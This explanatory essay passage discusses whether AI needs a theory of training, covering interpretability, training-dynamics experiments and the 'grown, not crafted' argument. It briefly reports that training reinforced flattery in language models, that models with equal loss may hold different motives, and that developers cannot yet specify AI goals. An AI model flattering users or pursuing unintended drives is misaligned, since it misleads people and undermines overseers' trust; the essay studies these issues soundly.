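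Others say that developers don't need theory because trial and error works. Current models show that it works very well for raising scores. Biderman's group objects to the habit of "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems until after shooting. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts without telling users. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. This supports the case for theory, though a patch is often good enough when developers can test for the problem. Theory would be most valuable for problems that tests don't reveal.

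A newer objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon's group thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly do so. That view has looked weaker since the autumn, when a model found the core of an algorithm that two experts had failed to find using a similar approach. The group's other reply still holds: people who oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

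### Studying the model or its training

Mechanistic interpretability looks for features and circuits in trained networks. Simon's group compares this work to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and thinks each field needs the other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal values, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability research gives that theory specific findings to explain, such as induction heads and the waves that networks use to do modular addition.

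Biderman's group argues that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint, so researchers can't tell a lasting mechanism from an accident of that training run. Researchers once focused on units that respond to a single category of image because such units are easy to interpret. Later experiments showed that these units made networks perform worse and were left over from early in training. Some interpretability tools even give plausible-looking results on networks with random weights.

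The group wants AI science to predict what training will produce, then to intervene during training, and eventually to design training that yields chosen properties. Its best example of progress is a prediction, made before the experiment, that a model is more likely to memorize text it sees late in training. The first tests found no such effect, but later tests with better methods did. Another group changed the point in training at which a language model developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and found that the model's gains in grammar depended on that representation. This experiment is stronger evidence of the dependence than finding the representation in a finished model would be.

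Studying how a model was trained can't replace examining the finished model, which is the one people use. Many developers also publish neither their checkpoints nor their training data. A theory of the loss can't distinguish between models with the same loss but different motives, so researchers have to test the models themselves, as Højmark's team did.

### "Grown, not crafted"

In "Grown, Not Crafted", the second chapter of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect powerful AI to end in disaster, argue that engineers build the process that produces an AI but do not design its mind. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, adds that such systems break many of the assumptions people make about their inventions. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, argues that gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior in training, even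 if this builds in drives that nobody intended. Its examples include flattery, which training often reinforced in language models.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes the book's conclusion but agrees that the complexity of AI models and the way developers train them prevent people from designing models that predictably follow instructions. Daniel Kunin, another of the 14 researchers behind learning mechanics, told Imbue something similar. A bridge designer's choices directly determine the bridge's structure, while a model designer's choices only shape the process that produces the model.

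It is accurate to describe models as grown, but the description can make training seem more mysterious than it is. Developers can forecast a large model's loss, choose its learning rate from small experiments, and expect simple skills to appear in a familiar order. Some grown models can also be understood in detail. Gradient descent produced ARC's 10-parameter network, and ARC can explain almost every mistake the network makes.

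Much of what people want to control in a model remains unpredictable, even in apparently simple cases. If a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it, Biderman's group reports that matching the training images to that share is not enough, and that no known training method gives the desired result. An AI's goals are much harder to measure than the people in its pictures, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers cannot yet specify those goals, the property that matters most to their argument.
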